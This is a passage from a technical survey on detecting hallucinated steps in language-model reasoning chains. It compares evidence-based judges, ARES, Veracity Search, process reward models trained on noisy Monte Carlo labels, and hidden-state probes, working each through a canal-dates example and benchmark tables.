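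Evidence-based judges also need a rule for claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. Liu and colleagues' definition would label these "unknown", but a yes-or-no judge has to pass or flag them. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) splits each factual step into small queries, searches the web, and flags the step if the evidence is conflicting or absent. This catches more false claims but also raises more false alarms, which users can then review. Kwon and colleagues instead trained their verifier to recognize missing evidence and write a search query. After they removed one necessary passage from each question, the models answered 44.9% of the questions correctly without a search and 85.8% with one.

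*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (Jeon, Yoo and Lee, 2026) presents GraphRail, which uses a language model only to extract claims and compares them using fixed rules. It checks agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. A small model converts the question, the documents and each reasoning step into triples such as (Suez Canal, opened in, 1869), and GraphRail matches triples by the similarity of their parts. It would label step 3 of the canal chain a "conflict" if the agent had already retrieved a document with the 1869 date, and "unsupported" if the agent had found no date. When it audits finished trajectories, GraphRail ignores documents that the agent retrieved after writing the step, so later evidence can't justify an earlier guess.

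Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with three language-model judges, using human labels for whole trajectories. GraphRail flags a trajectory if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if the agent never found evidence that the question required. The table shows results for the Search-R1 agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The false-alarm rates and the last row are calculated from the study's finding that 45.2% of these trajectories contained no error.

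| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail, 4-billion-parameter extractor | 58.1% | 96.0% | 84% | 94.3 |
| Self-RAG | 66.5% | 60.9% | 37% | 61.0 |
| IBM Granite | 73.9% | 63.1% | 27% | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8% | 56.2% | 14% | 56.7 |
| Flag every trajectory | 54.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.8 |

Jeon and colleagues emphasize F6, which weights recall far more heavily than precision. GraphRail has the highest F6 of the four systems, but flagging every trajectory would score even higher. GPT-4.1-mini misses 44% of the faulty trajectories, yet it separates faulty trajectories from sound ones much better than GraphRail does. Its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate by 42 percentage points, compared with only 12 for GraphRail. GraphRail may raise some false alarms because correct conclusions often don't appear in any document. For example, it could flag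 step 7 of the canal chain because few documents mention that the two openings were 45 years apart.

### Judging steps only from sound premises

You and colleagues' own method, Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), addresses the problem of false premises in the prefix. It starts from base claims that it takes as given, such as the facts in a question or a retrieved document, and judges each step using only those claims and earlier steps that have passed. Since a judge is often unsure whether a step should pass, ARES repeats the process many times:

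1. Begin a run with the base claims as premises.
2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the premises support the next step, and record the probability.
3. Add the step to the premises with that probability. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.
5. After N runs, average the probabilities recorded for each step, and flag steps whose average is below a threshold.

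To run ARES on the canal chain, we need to write the steps as complete claims. The equation "1914 − 1859 = 55" is true regardless of when the canals opened, so step 4 becomes "the openings were 55 years apart". The base claims are the question and a document with the correct dates.

Suppose the judge gives steps 1 and 2 a probability of 1 and step 3 a probability of 0.2. The wrong date then becomes a premise in 20% of runs. Suppose that in those runs the judge gives steps 4 and 5 a probability of 1 but steps 6 to 8 only 0.5, because the premises contradict each other. In the other 80%, it gives steps 4 and 5 a probability of 0 and steps 6 to 8 a probability of 1. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for step 4 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 for step 6.

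| Step as a full claim | Judge given all earlier steps | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question asks for the full decades between two openings. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. The Panama Canal opened in 1914. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3. The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4. The openings were 55 years apart. | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5. The gap contains five full decades. | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 6. Digging began in 1859, but the Suez Canal opened in 1869. | 0.5 | 0.9 |
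| 7. The openings were 45 years apart. | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 8. The gap contains four full decades. | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, ARES flags steps 3, 4 and 5, which matches the prefix state. But its flags at steps 4 and 5 would be false alarms under a labelling rule that counts only new errors.

You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For a chain of T steps, every average is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

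N ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For the canal chain, 254 runs give an accuracy of 0.1 with 90% probability. Those runs would require 2,032 judgments, but many repeat the same step with the same premises, so ARES reuses the results and needs at most 17 calls to the judge. The guarantee covers only the error from sampling, not any error in the judge's probabilities.

If the judge had fully accepted the 1859 date, every run would have included it, and the ARES scores for steps 4 to 8 would have matched those in the middle column. A single miss at step 3 would have caused two more at steps 4 and 5. Similarly, wrongly rejecting a sound step can remove a premise that later steps need. So although ARES stops a detected error from spreading, it can spread the judge's own mistakes.

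The table below gives results with GPT-4o-mini as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

| What the judge receives | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base claims and sampled sound steps (ARES) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Base claims and all earlier steps | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Base claims only | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
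| The whole chain | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

You et al. built the first two datasets so that one missing rule or ingredient would make all dependent steps unsound. ARES far outperforms the other methods on these datasets, and on ClaimTrees it stays above 0.89 even for chains of 50 steps. On the two existing benchmarks, it does about as well as the best simpler method. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, it was slightly worse than the best alternative on PRMBench and clearly worse on DeltaBench. You et al. point out that errors spread less in these benchmarks and that the labels don't always reflect the spread when it happens. ARES is therefore most useful when errors carry forward and the underlying judge is already good at assessing single steps.

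### Finding the labels that best explain the answer

Kim and colleagues' method, Veracity Search, labels all the steps together. It gives each step a hidden variable that is either true or false, so that a chain of eight steps has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of labels. If v is one such set, Veracity Search scores it by the probability that a language model assigns to the labels followed by the correct answer:

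R(v) = P(v given the question and chain) × P(correct answer given the question, chain and v)

The idea is that correct labels should make the correct answer easier to predict. If the model knows that step 3 of the canal chain is false, for example, it should be more likely to answer "four". The search has three stages:

1. Go through the chain in order, trying both labels for each step and keeping the one that gives the higher score with the correct answer.
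2. Choose a step at random and flip its label. If the score rises, keep the change. If it falls, keep the change with probability (new score / old score)^β.
3. Repeat the second stage, typically 200 times, while gradually increasing β so that the search becomes less likely to accept a worse score.

Suppose changing step 3 from true to false halves the first factor in R(v) but triples the second. The score rises by 50%, so the search keeps the change. Reversing it later would reduce the score by a third. The search would accept the reversal 67% of the time with β = 1 but less than 2% of the time with β = 10. Allowing some moves that lower the score early on helps the search escape from a set of labels that no single flip can improve.

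Veracity Search needs the correct answer, which a detector normally doesn't have. Kim and colleagues therefore used labels from Veracity Search to train a second verifier, Amortized Veracity Inference (AVI). AVI receives the question and the chain, with "Unknown" in place of the answer, and labels all the steps in one response.

With Qwen3-8B, Veracity Search labelled 94.5% of steps correctly on logic puzzles, 93.1% on common-sense questions and 75.1% on school mathematics. The best of four prompted judges, all of which also received the correct answer, scored 69.2%, 59.0% and 69.5%. Kim and colleagues created the errors in the logic and common-sense sets by negating true statements, which suits the method because marking a negated statement as false reveals the true one. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics, where knowing that a number is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

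Veracity Search also did well on mistakes that a model made on its own. On chains written by Qwen3-4B, its verdicts matched labels from the stronger model GPT-4.1 on 92% of steps in logic puzzles and 86% in common-sense questions, compared with 74% and 59% for a prompted judge. These figures combine false alarms and misses, so they don't give f or m separately.

AVI kept most of this accuracy without the answer. On logic puzzles with deliberately added errors, it labelled about 96% of steps correctly, compared with about 66% for the prompted judge. Kim and colleagues then negated every statement that AVI had flagged and had Qwen3-8B answer from the corrected chain. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the longest puzzles from 52% to 81%. The gain was much smaller with naturally occurring errors. In a similar test with Qwen3-4B, using AVI's labels raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.0%, while using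 the prompted judge's labels lowered it to 69.7%.

Because the method relies on the answer, it can also miss errors that leave the answer unchanged. In the earlier yes-or-no version of the canal question, the wrong date still gives the right answer, so labelling step 3 as false may hardly change the probability of that answer. The second factor in R(v) then doesn't help choose the label, which depends on the first factor, the model's own unaided judgment of the step. AVI can learn from these labels to miss the same errors, even though it never receives the answer.

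## Process reward models and the noise in their training labels

A process reward model (PRM) returns a correctness score for each reasoning step. Most PRMs generate no text, so they can score every step of a chain in a single pass, which takes much less compute than running a generative verifier. PRMs are difficult to train because they need a very large number of labelled steps, and paying people to label them is expensive. Automatic labelling methods make systematic mistakes, which the PRM also learns.

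### How a PRM produces a score

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with a language model already tuned for mathematics and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token (a piece of text), with two small layers that output a number. They read off this number at the last token of each step, when the model has processed the question, the earlier steps and the whole current step, but nothing that comes later.

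Training compares each score r, which lies between 0 and 1, with a label y. A hard label is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, while a soft label can take any value in between. The usual loss for hard labels, summed over all steps, is

loss = −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step's label is 1 ("correct") and 2.30 if the label is 0. If the PRM cannot tell a group of steps apart, the loss is lowest when its score for them equals the fraction labelled 1. The score therefore estimates how often such steps are labelled "correct". If a labelling method regularly marks a certain kind of sound step as wrong, a well-trained PRM will give those steps low scores, and more data from the same method won't correct this.

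A threshold turns the scores into verdicts. Gan and colleagues take the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error, and count the chain as correct if there is no such step. Some PRMs produce scores for which 0.5 has no special meaning. For three of these, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. This inflates their results on that part, because the same data is used to choose the threshold and to measure performance.

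Zhang and colleagues also discard every step after the first one labelled wrong. With accurate labels, the canal chain would contribute only steps 1 to 3, and the PRM would never train on the correction at step 6. This may partly explain why the PRMs that Yang and colleagues tested rejected so many self-corrected solutions.

### Labels from eight continuations

Monte Carlo estimation needs only questions with known answers. It cuts a chain after a given step, has a language model (the completer) write several continuations, and counts how many reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. Their soft label was the share that succeeded, and their hard label was "correct" if at least one did.

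Suppose a completer that answers the canal question correctly three times out of four continues the chain from each of its first five steps.

| Chain cut after | Continuations reaching "four" | Soft label | Hard label | The step itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct | sound |
| Step 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct | sound |
| Step 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | correct | hallucinated |
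| Step 4 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct | sound |
| Step 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | wrong | sound |

Three continuations from step 3 correct the date and reach the right answer, so the hallucinated step is labeled "correct". By step 5 the chain has settled on five decades, and no continuation reaches the right answer. The first "wrong" label therefore comes two steps late, on a step that adds no new falsehood. The soft labels have a different fault, since steps 1 and 2 score only 0.75 even though both are sound.

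If each continuation has a probability q of reaching the right answer, the hard label is "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸

When a completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step 30% of the time, the step has a 94% chance of being labelled correct. A correct step can also be labelled wrong if the question is too hard for the completer. If the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, the step has a 66% chance of being labelled wrong.

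No threshold fixes both problems, because the counts are the same whether the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time or succeeds from a sound step 5% of the time. More continuations would estimate q more precisely but would not show whether the step was wrong or sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels, using seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

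Both mistakes carry over into the trained PRM. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave that step 89 out of 100 and the next step, which relied on it, 87. In another example, the same PRM gave only 40 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

### Future success and present correctness

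Monte Carlo estimation measures the chance that a particular completer will succeed from a particular point, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. The 0.375 at step 3 of the canal chain is a reasonable forecast of the completer's success, but it is not the probability that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. A completer that always caught the wrong date would raise the figure to 1 even though the date in step 3 would still be wrong.

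Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a model to forecast a response's final score at every token. According to the paper, this forecast "captures expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality". In its example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The forecast falls sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow, even though the list still contains the error. When trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels, the method reached an average F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, the best result among the compared methods that used only such labels. A PRM trained with step labels scored 78.3.

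A forecast can still help a detector determine whether a chain is worth continuing, but it is a poor guide to whether the latest step is false, particularly when the model is good at correcting its own mistakes.

When Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths for labelling a step correct, results worsened as the threshold rose. A higher threshold does catch more mistakes that are repaired later in the solution. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled correct because of very few successful continuations act like wrong labels in training, since those successes often come from later self-correction. But a higher threshold also marks more sound steps on hard questions as wrong, and this effect was probably larger in Zhang and colleagues' data.

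### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, each on different labels. Two used Monte Carlo labels, one from the public Math-Shepherd dataset and one from the team's own collection of 860,000 solutions. The third used labels from a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of the same 860,000 solutions. The fourth used PRM800K, a public set of human step labels.

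The middle columns of the table show performance on OlympiadBench, one of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The last column gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions in a best-of-8 test, where the PRM selects one of eight answers to each question.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Average ProcessBench F1 | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
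| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The judge's labels roughly doubled the share of first errors located on OlympiadBench, and reduced the chain false-alarm rate A from 59% to 3%. One would expect this if the completer often failed on hard questions and so labeled sound steps "wrong". On GSM8K's grade-school problems, where the completer seldom fails, the team's Monte Carlo labels produced the best F1 of the four sources, 74.0.

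The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K also differs in its questions and solutions. Still, training on PRM800K gave the highest average F1 with less than a third as many solutions as the Qwen data. The resulting PRM also did best on the two harder sets, even though all of PRM800K's questions come from MATH.

Best-of-8 ranks the last three rows of the table in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 rewarding only a right final answer, so a PRM may score lower for correctly rejecting a solution that has a right answer but a faulty step. They also tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38% of them on average, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 4%.

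The reversal is weak evidence, because the three scores are within one percentage point of each other and all fall below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote over the eight answers. A later comparison suggests that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes between PRMs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested ten PRMs on three sets of mathematics questions, and every one averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, including one with a ProcessBench F1 of 26.6 and another with 73.5. A good best-of-8 result is therefore weak evidence of how well a PRM would work as a step judge.

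Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-8 may also end up with one that mostly assesses the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Some of these low scores are deserved, since a wrong answer is also an error. But the team's own PRMs scored the final step lowest much less often on the same solutions, so the solutions alone can't explain the pattern. A detector built on one of the four public PRMs would tend to get its strongest warning after the chain was already finished.

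### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to reduce the label noise. They kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on these solutions did about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on the full set with Monte Carlo labels.

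A hypothetical example shows why it helps to keep only the solutions where Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agree on the first error. Suppose Monte Carlo estimation locates the first error correctly in 60% of solutions and the judge does so in 70%, independently of each other. Both are right in 42% of solutions and both wrong in 12%. If they pick the same wrong step in one tenth of the cases where both are wrong, the filter keeps 43.2% of the solutions, and 97% of those have the right label.

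The two methods probably do not err independently, since a confusing solution can mislead both. The filter then keeps some mistakes that both methods make. It also removes a disproportionate number of hard solutions, which are the most important ones for training a PRM.

Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward, probably because soft labels still gave many sound steps a value below 1. Zhang and colleagues used hard labels with consensus filtering for their released PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version 78.3.

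### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

Consensus filtering requires a large judge to read every solution. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to clean the labels using only information from the completer. They first measured the completer's "self-confidence" on each question, the share of its own attempts that reach the right answer. When the completer placed the first error too early, it usually had low self-confidence on that question. When it misplaced the first error on a question it usually solved, it tended to place it too late, often by only a step or two.

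SCAN therefore applies Monte Carlo estimation only to wrong solutions of questions that the completer solves fairly often. It accepts right solutions of such questions as error-free without checking their steps, which saves most of the computation. It then adjusts the labels in two ways:

1. For the two steps just before the apparent first error, it replaces the hard label with a soft one, because the real error may lie there.
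2. It divides each soft label by the completer's self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1, so that a weak completer doesn't pull down the labels of sound steps.

In the canal chain, the apparent first error is step 5 and the self-confidence is 0.75. Steps 1 and 2 keep the hard label "correct", while step 3 gets the label 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 and step 4 gets 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. Step 3, the hallucinated step, no longer counts as fully correct, but its label is still higher than that of step 4, which is sound.

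With 197,000 solutions, SCAN reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for human labels. Ding and colleagues also describe this as an improvement from 19.9, which was the base model's score as a prompted judge, before any PRM training. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN PRM accepted only 48% of correct solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM trained on human labels. Its F1 is higher because it locates more errors, but its chain false-alarm rate is four times as high.

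Xie and colleagues deal more directly with repaired mistakes. A language model reads each successful continuation and decides whether it reached the right answer by correcting the step under test. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the canal example, all three successes after step 3 depend on correcting the date, so the label of step 3 changes to "wrong". Across the seven completers, the method raised agreement with human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%, which still left nearly a third of the labels in disagreement.

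The remaining noise includes correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer. A failed continuation doesn't show whether the error was in the step or in what came after it, so Xie and colleagues use the PRM to revise these labels. They train it once, score all the training steps, and replace any label that differs from the score by more than a set amount. They then retrain it and repeat the process, with limits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This works if the PRM has learned a general pattern that exposes isolated wrong labels. If the wrong labels follow a pattern, the PRM may have learned that pattern too, and the revision will preserve it.

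Average F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the correction for repaired mistakes, and to 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. The training solutions stayed the same throughout, so the gains can be attributed to the labels and the retraining. On OlympiadBench, the share of first errors located rose from 13% to 36%, but the share of correct solutions accepted stayed at about 60%. The method thus seems to have been much better at fixing wrong steps labelled correct than sound steps labelled wrong, at least on hard problems.

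*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels steps without using continuations. It measures how much a step raises the log-probability that a model assigns to the right answer, and subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. If step 3 lowered the probability of "four" from 0.4 to 0.1 and raised that of "five" from 0.2 to 0.6, its score with "five" as the only wrong answer would be ln(0.1/0.4) − ln(0.6/0.2) = −2.5. This took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling and raised the resulting PRM's score on PRMBench from 38.8 to 58.8. The method avoids the randomness of eight samples but, like Veracity Search, can miss a false step that leaves the answer unchanged.

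### Labels without continuations or answers

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) generates steps whose labels a program can compute exactly. It uses planning problems, such as moving blocks into a required arrangement, written in a formal language that specifies when each action is possible. A program proposes good and bad actions, and a planner grades them, using a method that always finds a shortest plan. An action scores 0 if it is impossible, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if it must later be undone, 0.75 if it is valid but inefficient, and 1 if it is on a shortest plan. Templates then turn the actions into English, yielding about a million labelled steps.

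These labels contain no sampling noise, but they grade progress as well as correctness, so they can penalize a move that is inefficient but not false. Pisano and Navigli also add the new steps to existing datasets instead of replacing those datasets, so their noise remains. The benefit was largest where the original labels were worst. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.0 when they added the planning data to Math-Shepherd and from 60.6 to 62.9 when they added it to PRM800K. Training the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM further on planning data raised its F1 only from 73.5 to 73.6. On questions outside mathematics, in subjects such as biology and logic, that PRM's score rose from 28.2 to 31.8, which is still low.

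Gadetsky and colleagues locate the first error without step labels or known answers. To score a candidate step, they insert a plus sign after each step before it and a minus sign after the candidate, then add up the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs. If the model gives step 3 of the canal chain a 60% chance of a minus and each of the other seven steps a 10% chance, a first error at step 3 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49, compared with 0.9⁷ × 0.4 = 0.19 for no error.

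They score about 13 chains together, so that the marks on earlier chains serve as examples for later ones. They then train the PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. This training can reward marking every chain the same way, such as with no errors, so they add a penalty when more than about three quarters of the choices fall on the first step or on "no error".

This removes the noise from answers and weak completers, but not the model's own misjudgments. Average F1 was about 48, compared with about 37 when the same model judged each chain separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may locate errors less well than the best supervised PRMs.

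### The best results so far

The table compares these methods with the strongest PRMs. As before, the last two columns refer to OlympiadBench.

| Judge | Source of training labels | Average ProcessBench F1 | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM | None | 48 | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | People | 56.5 | 36% | 87% |
| Xie and colleagues' PRM | Corrected Monte Carlo | 57.4 | 36% | 61% |
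| SCAN | Corrected Monte Carlo | 59.1 | 44% | 48% |
| Pisano and Navigli's PRM | People and planning problems | 62.9 | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Consensus filtering | 73.5 | 56% | 86% |
| GPRM-14B | Inserted errors and people | 75.8 | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Consensus filtering | 78.3 | 68% | 82% |
| o1-mini, prompted | No PRM training | 87.9 | 80% | 96% |

The two PRMs trained on corrected Monte Carlo labels have slightly higher F1 scores than the one trained on human labels, but they reject 39% and 52% of correct Olympiad-level solutions. The PRM with planning data rejects 47%, although the main cause seems to be a change in the training objective. When Pisano and Navigli trained on PRM800K with graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, that change alone reduced the share of correct solutions accepted from 87% to 56%. The older PRM trained on human labels could be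 the better choice for a detector that should not flag correct reasoning.

The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, from January 2025, still has the highest ProcessBench score of any PRM in these comparisons. In September 2026, Gan and colleagues also found a Qwen PRM strongest overall, although their own method beat it on MATH. But o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that was not specially trained to judge steps, scored nearly ten points higher on ProcessBench than the best PRM.

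The closest recent competitor is *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller model that writes an analysis before each verdict. The researchers trained it partly on solutions into which they had inserted errors at known locations. To judge a step, GPRM receives the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. In the researchers' analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases with a misplaced first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the judge no longer penalized detours that later proved useful. A live detector using GPRM would have to generate a complete continuation before it could judge the current step.

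## Probes that read the model's hidden states

PRMs and generative verifiers need a second model, or a second run of the same one, to read the reasoning. A probe uses the hidden states that the model that wrote the reasoning has already computed. A hidden state is a list of numbers, and the model computes one for every token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

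The simplest probe is a logistic regression. If z is the list of numbers for a step, its hallucination score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + k))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant k to fit labelled steps, while the language model stays unchanged. Scoring a step this way takes about 4,096 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for each token Llama generates. Larger probes still take little compute. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) used small transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters, which ran 2.6 to 25 times as fast as leading PRMs.

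A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company can run one on its own closed model, but customers who receive only text cannot. Each model also needs its own probe, because the same position in the hidden-state vector means different things in different models. Asking a model to judge its own text is a poor substitute. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), two Llama models that did this with long texts reached AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68.

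### Turning a step into one vector

A step has many tokens, so a step probe must first combine their hidden states into one vector. Probes usually average them, but Lu and colleagues argue that averaging hides new errors.

If the average covers the whole prefix, the current step's weight is its share of the tokens. With steps of equal length, that share is 1/2 at step 2, 1/8 at step 8 and 1/32 at step 32, so a false statement late in the chain hardly changes the averaged vector. DeepSeek chains in their data average about 32 steps.

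Averaging within a single step underweights its last tokens. Later hidden states reflect earlier tokens, but earlier ones cannot reflect later tokens. Lu and colleagues treat each hidden state as the state before the step plus one change for every token since. In an average over L tokens, the change made by token k then has a weight of

1 − (k − 1)/L

Step 3 of the canal chain, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", has six tokens if each word counts as one. The change at the first token has a weight of 1, while the change at the sixth, the wrong date, has a weight of only 1/6.

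Lu and colleagues therefore use only the current step and give later tokens more weight:

w_j = (j − 1)/(L − 1)

α_j = exp(w_j) / Σ exp(w_i), summing over all L tokens

z̃ = Σ α_j h_j

Here h_j is the hidden state of token j and α_j is its weight. The last token always has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the first. In the canal example, the six weights are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.26, so the hidden state at "1859" counts for 26% of the total, compared with 17% under equal weights. The last operation, normalisation, divides z̃ by its length, so every step vector has length 1 and the probe can use only its direction.

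The choice of layer makes a modest difference. On Llama, AUC was 82.7% at layer 2, 88.0% at layer 16 and 87.2% at layer 30. AUC on the other two models was also highest between layers 16 and 20, so Lu and colleagues used those layers.

### Results on three models

The table compares the step probe with three baselines, all trained on the same labels from Claude. TTPD fits a direction to separate true statements from false ones, and SAPLMA feeds averaged hidden states into a small neural network. The prefix average is Lu and colleagues' probe without the new weighting. Each cell gives AUC, accuracy and F1 in percent.

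| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 60.44 / 59.81 / 68.51 | 57.51 / 75.06 / 62.24 | 68.32 / 48.91 / 55.22 |
| SAPLMA | 82.83 / 76.01 / 65.64 | 82.04 / 74.24 / 62.73 | 90.93 / 91.64 / 63.93 |
| Prefix average | 82.27 / 75.20 / 64.26 | 80.95 / 73.50 / 61.38 | 90.38 / 91.19 / 62.24 |
| Lu and colleagues' probe | 87.83 / 80.37 / 72.42 | 86.70 / 78.65 / 69.65 | 93.27 / 92.74 / 67.27 |

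Much of the gain over the prefix average seems to come from leaving out earlier steps. On Llama, using only the last token of the current step gave an AUC of 85.5%, and taking the largest value in each position gave 86.2%. The last-token result also shows that the argument about changes is incomplete, because if hidden states simply added up, the last one would contain every change in full and should have worked best.

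Lu and colleagues report "over 87% accuracy", but 87% matches the step probe's AUC on Llama and, after rounding, on Qwen. The probe's accuracy is about 80% on those two models and 93% on DeepSeek, where a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 86% of steps.

If the test steps have the same base rates as the full dataset, the probe's error rates can be roughly estimated from its accuracy and F1. By this estimate, the probe misses about 34% of hallucinated steps on Llama, 32% on Qwen and 46% on DeepSeek, with false-alarm rates of about 11%, 15% and 1%. DeepSeek thus appears to have the highest miss rate at the threshold used, even though it has the best AUC.

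### Errors early and late in the chain

The results change a lot along the chain, which these averages don't show. Lu and colleagues divided Llama's chains into thirds and tested five versions of the probe, whose results were similar to one another. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall.

| | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.82 |
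| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Precision | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.31–0.34 | over 0.80 |
| Base rate (estimated) | 14% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate (estimated) | 2% | 33% |

Recall can rise while AUC falls because only recall depends on the threshold, which stayed at 0.5. Late in the chain, both sound and hallucinated steps tend to score higher, so the probe catches more hallucinations but also flags many more sound steps. Precision stays the same only because hallucinations have become about four times as common.

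The probe flags only about a third of hallucinated steps in the first part of the chain, compared with about two thirds on average. This is a problem for a detector meant to warn early, because a warning is most useful before the model has built much on a mistake. If only later bad steps trigger the alarm, the detection delay grows.

By these estimates, a flag multiplies the odds of hallucination by about 18 in the first third of the chain but by only 2.4 in the last third. A detector that used one pair of error rates for the whole chain would underweight early flags and overweight late ones. Since the probe ranks early steps better than late ones, a lower threshold at the start could recover some of the missed hallucinations, but it would also produce more false alarms.

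With base rates like these, a judge that used only position, scoring later steps higher, would reach an AUC of about 0.7 over the whole chain. The step probe's AUC is at least 0.82 within both the first and the last third of the chain, so it clearly uses more than position.

### Looking for a sudden jump

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look at how the hidden state moves from one step to the next. Their idea is that sound reasoning moves in fairly regular ways, so the first error should appear as an unusual jump. They begin with a "teacher" that knows the correct step labels:

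1. Average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each step.
2. In each chain, subtract the average vector of the correct steps and divide by their spread. This removes differences due to topic and style.
3. Find the 16 directions that best separate first errors from correct steps, and keep only each step's position along them.
4. Measure how far the step is from the centre, how far it moved from the previous step, how much that movement changed, and whether it continued in the same direction. Also average the recent movement over three steps.
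5. Feed these measurements into a small neural network, which returns the probability of an error.

The third operation is contrastive principal component analysis. It takes the directions with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

where μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of first errors, with later error steps included at a reduced weight. The last term penalises directions in which correct steps already vary a lot.

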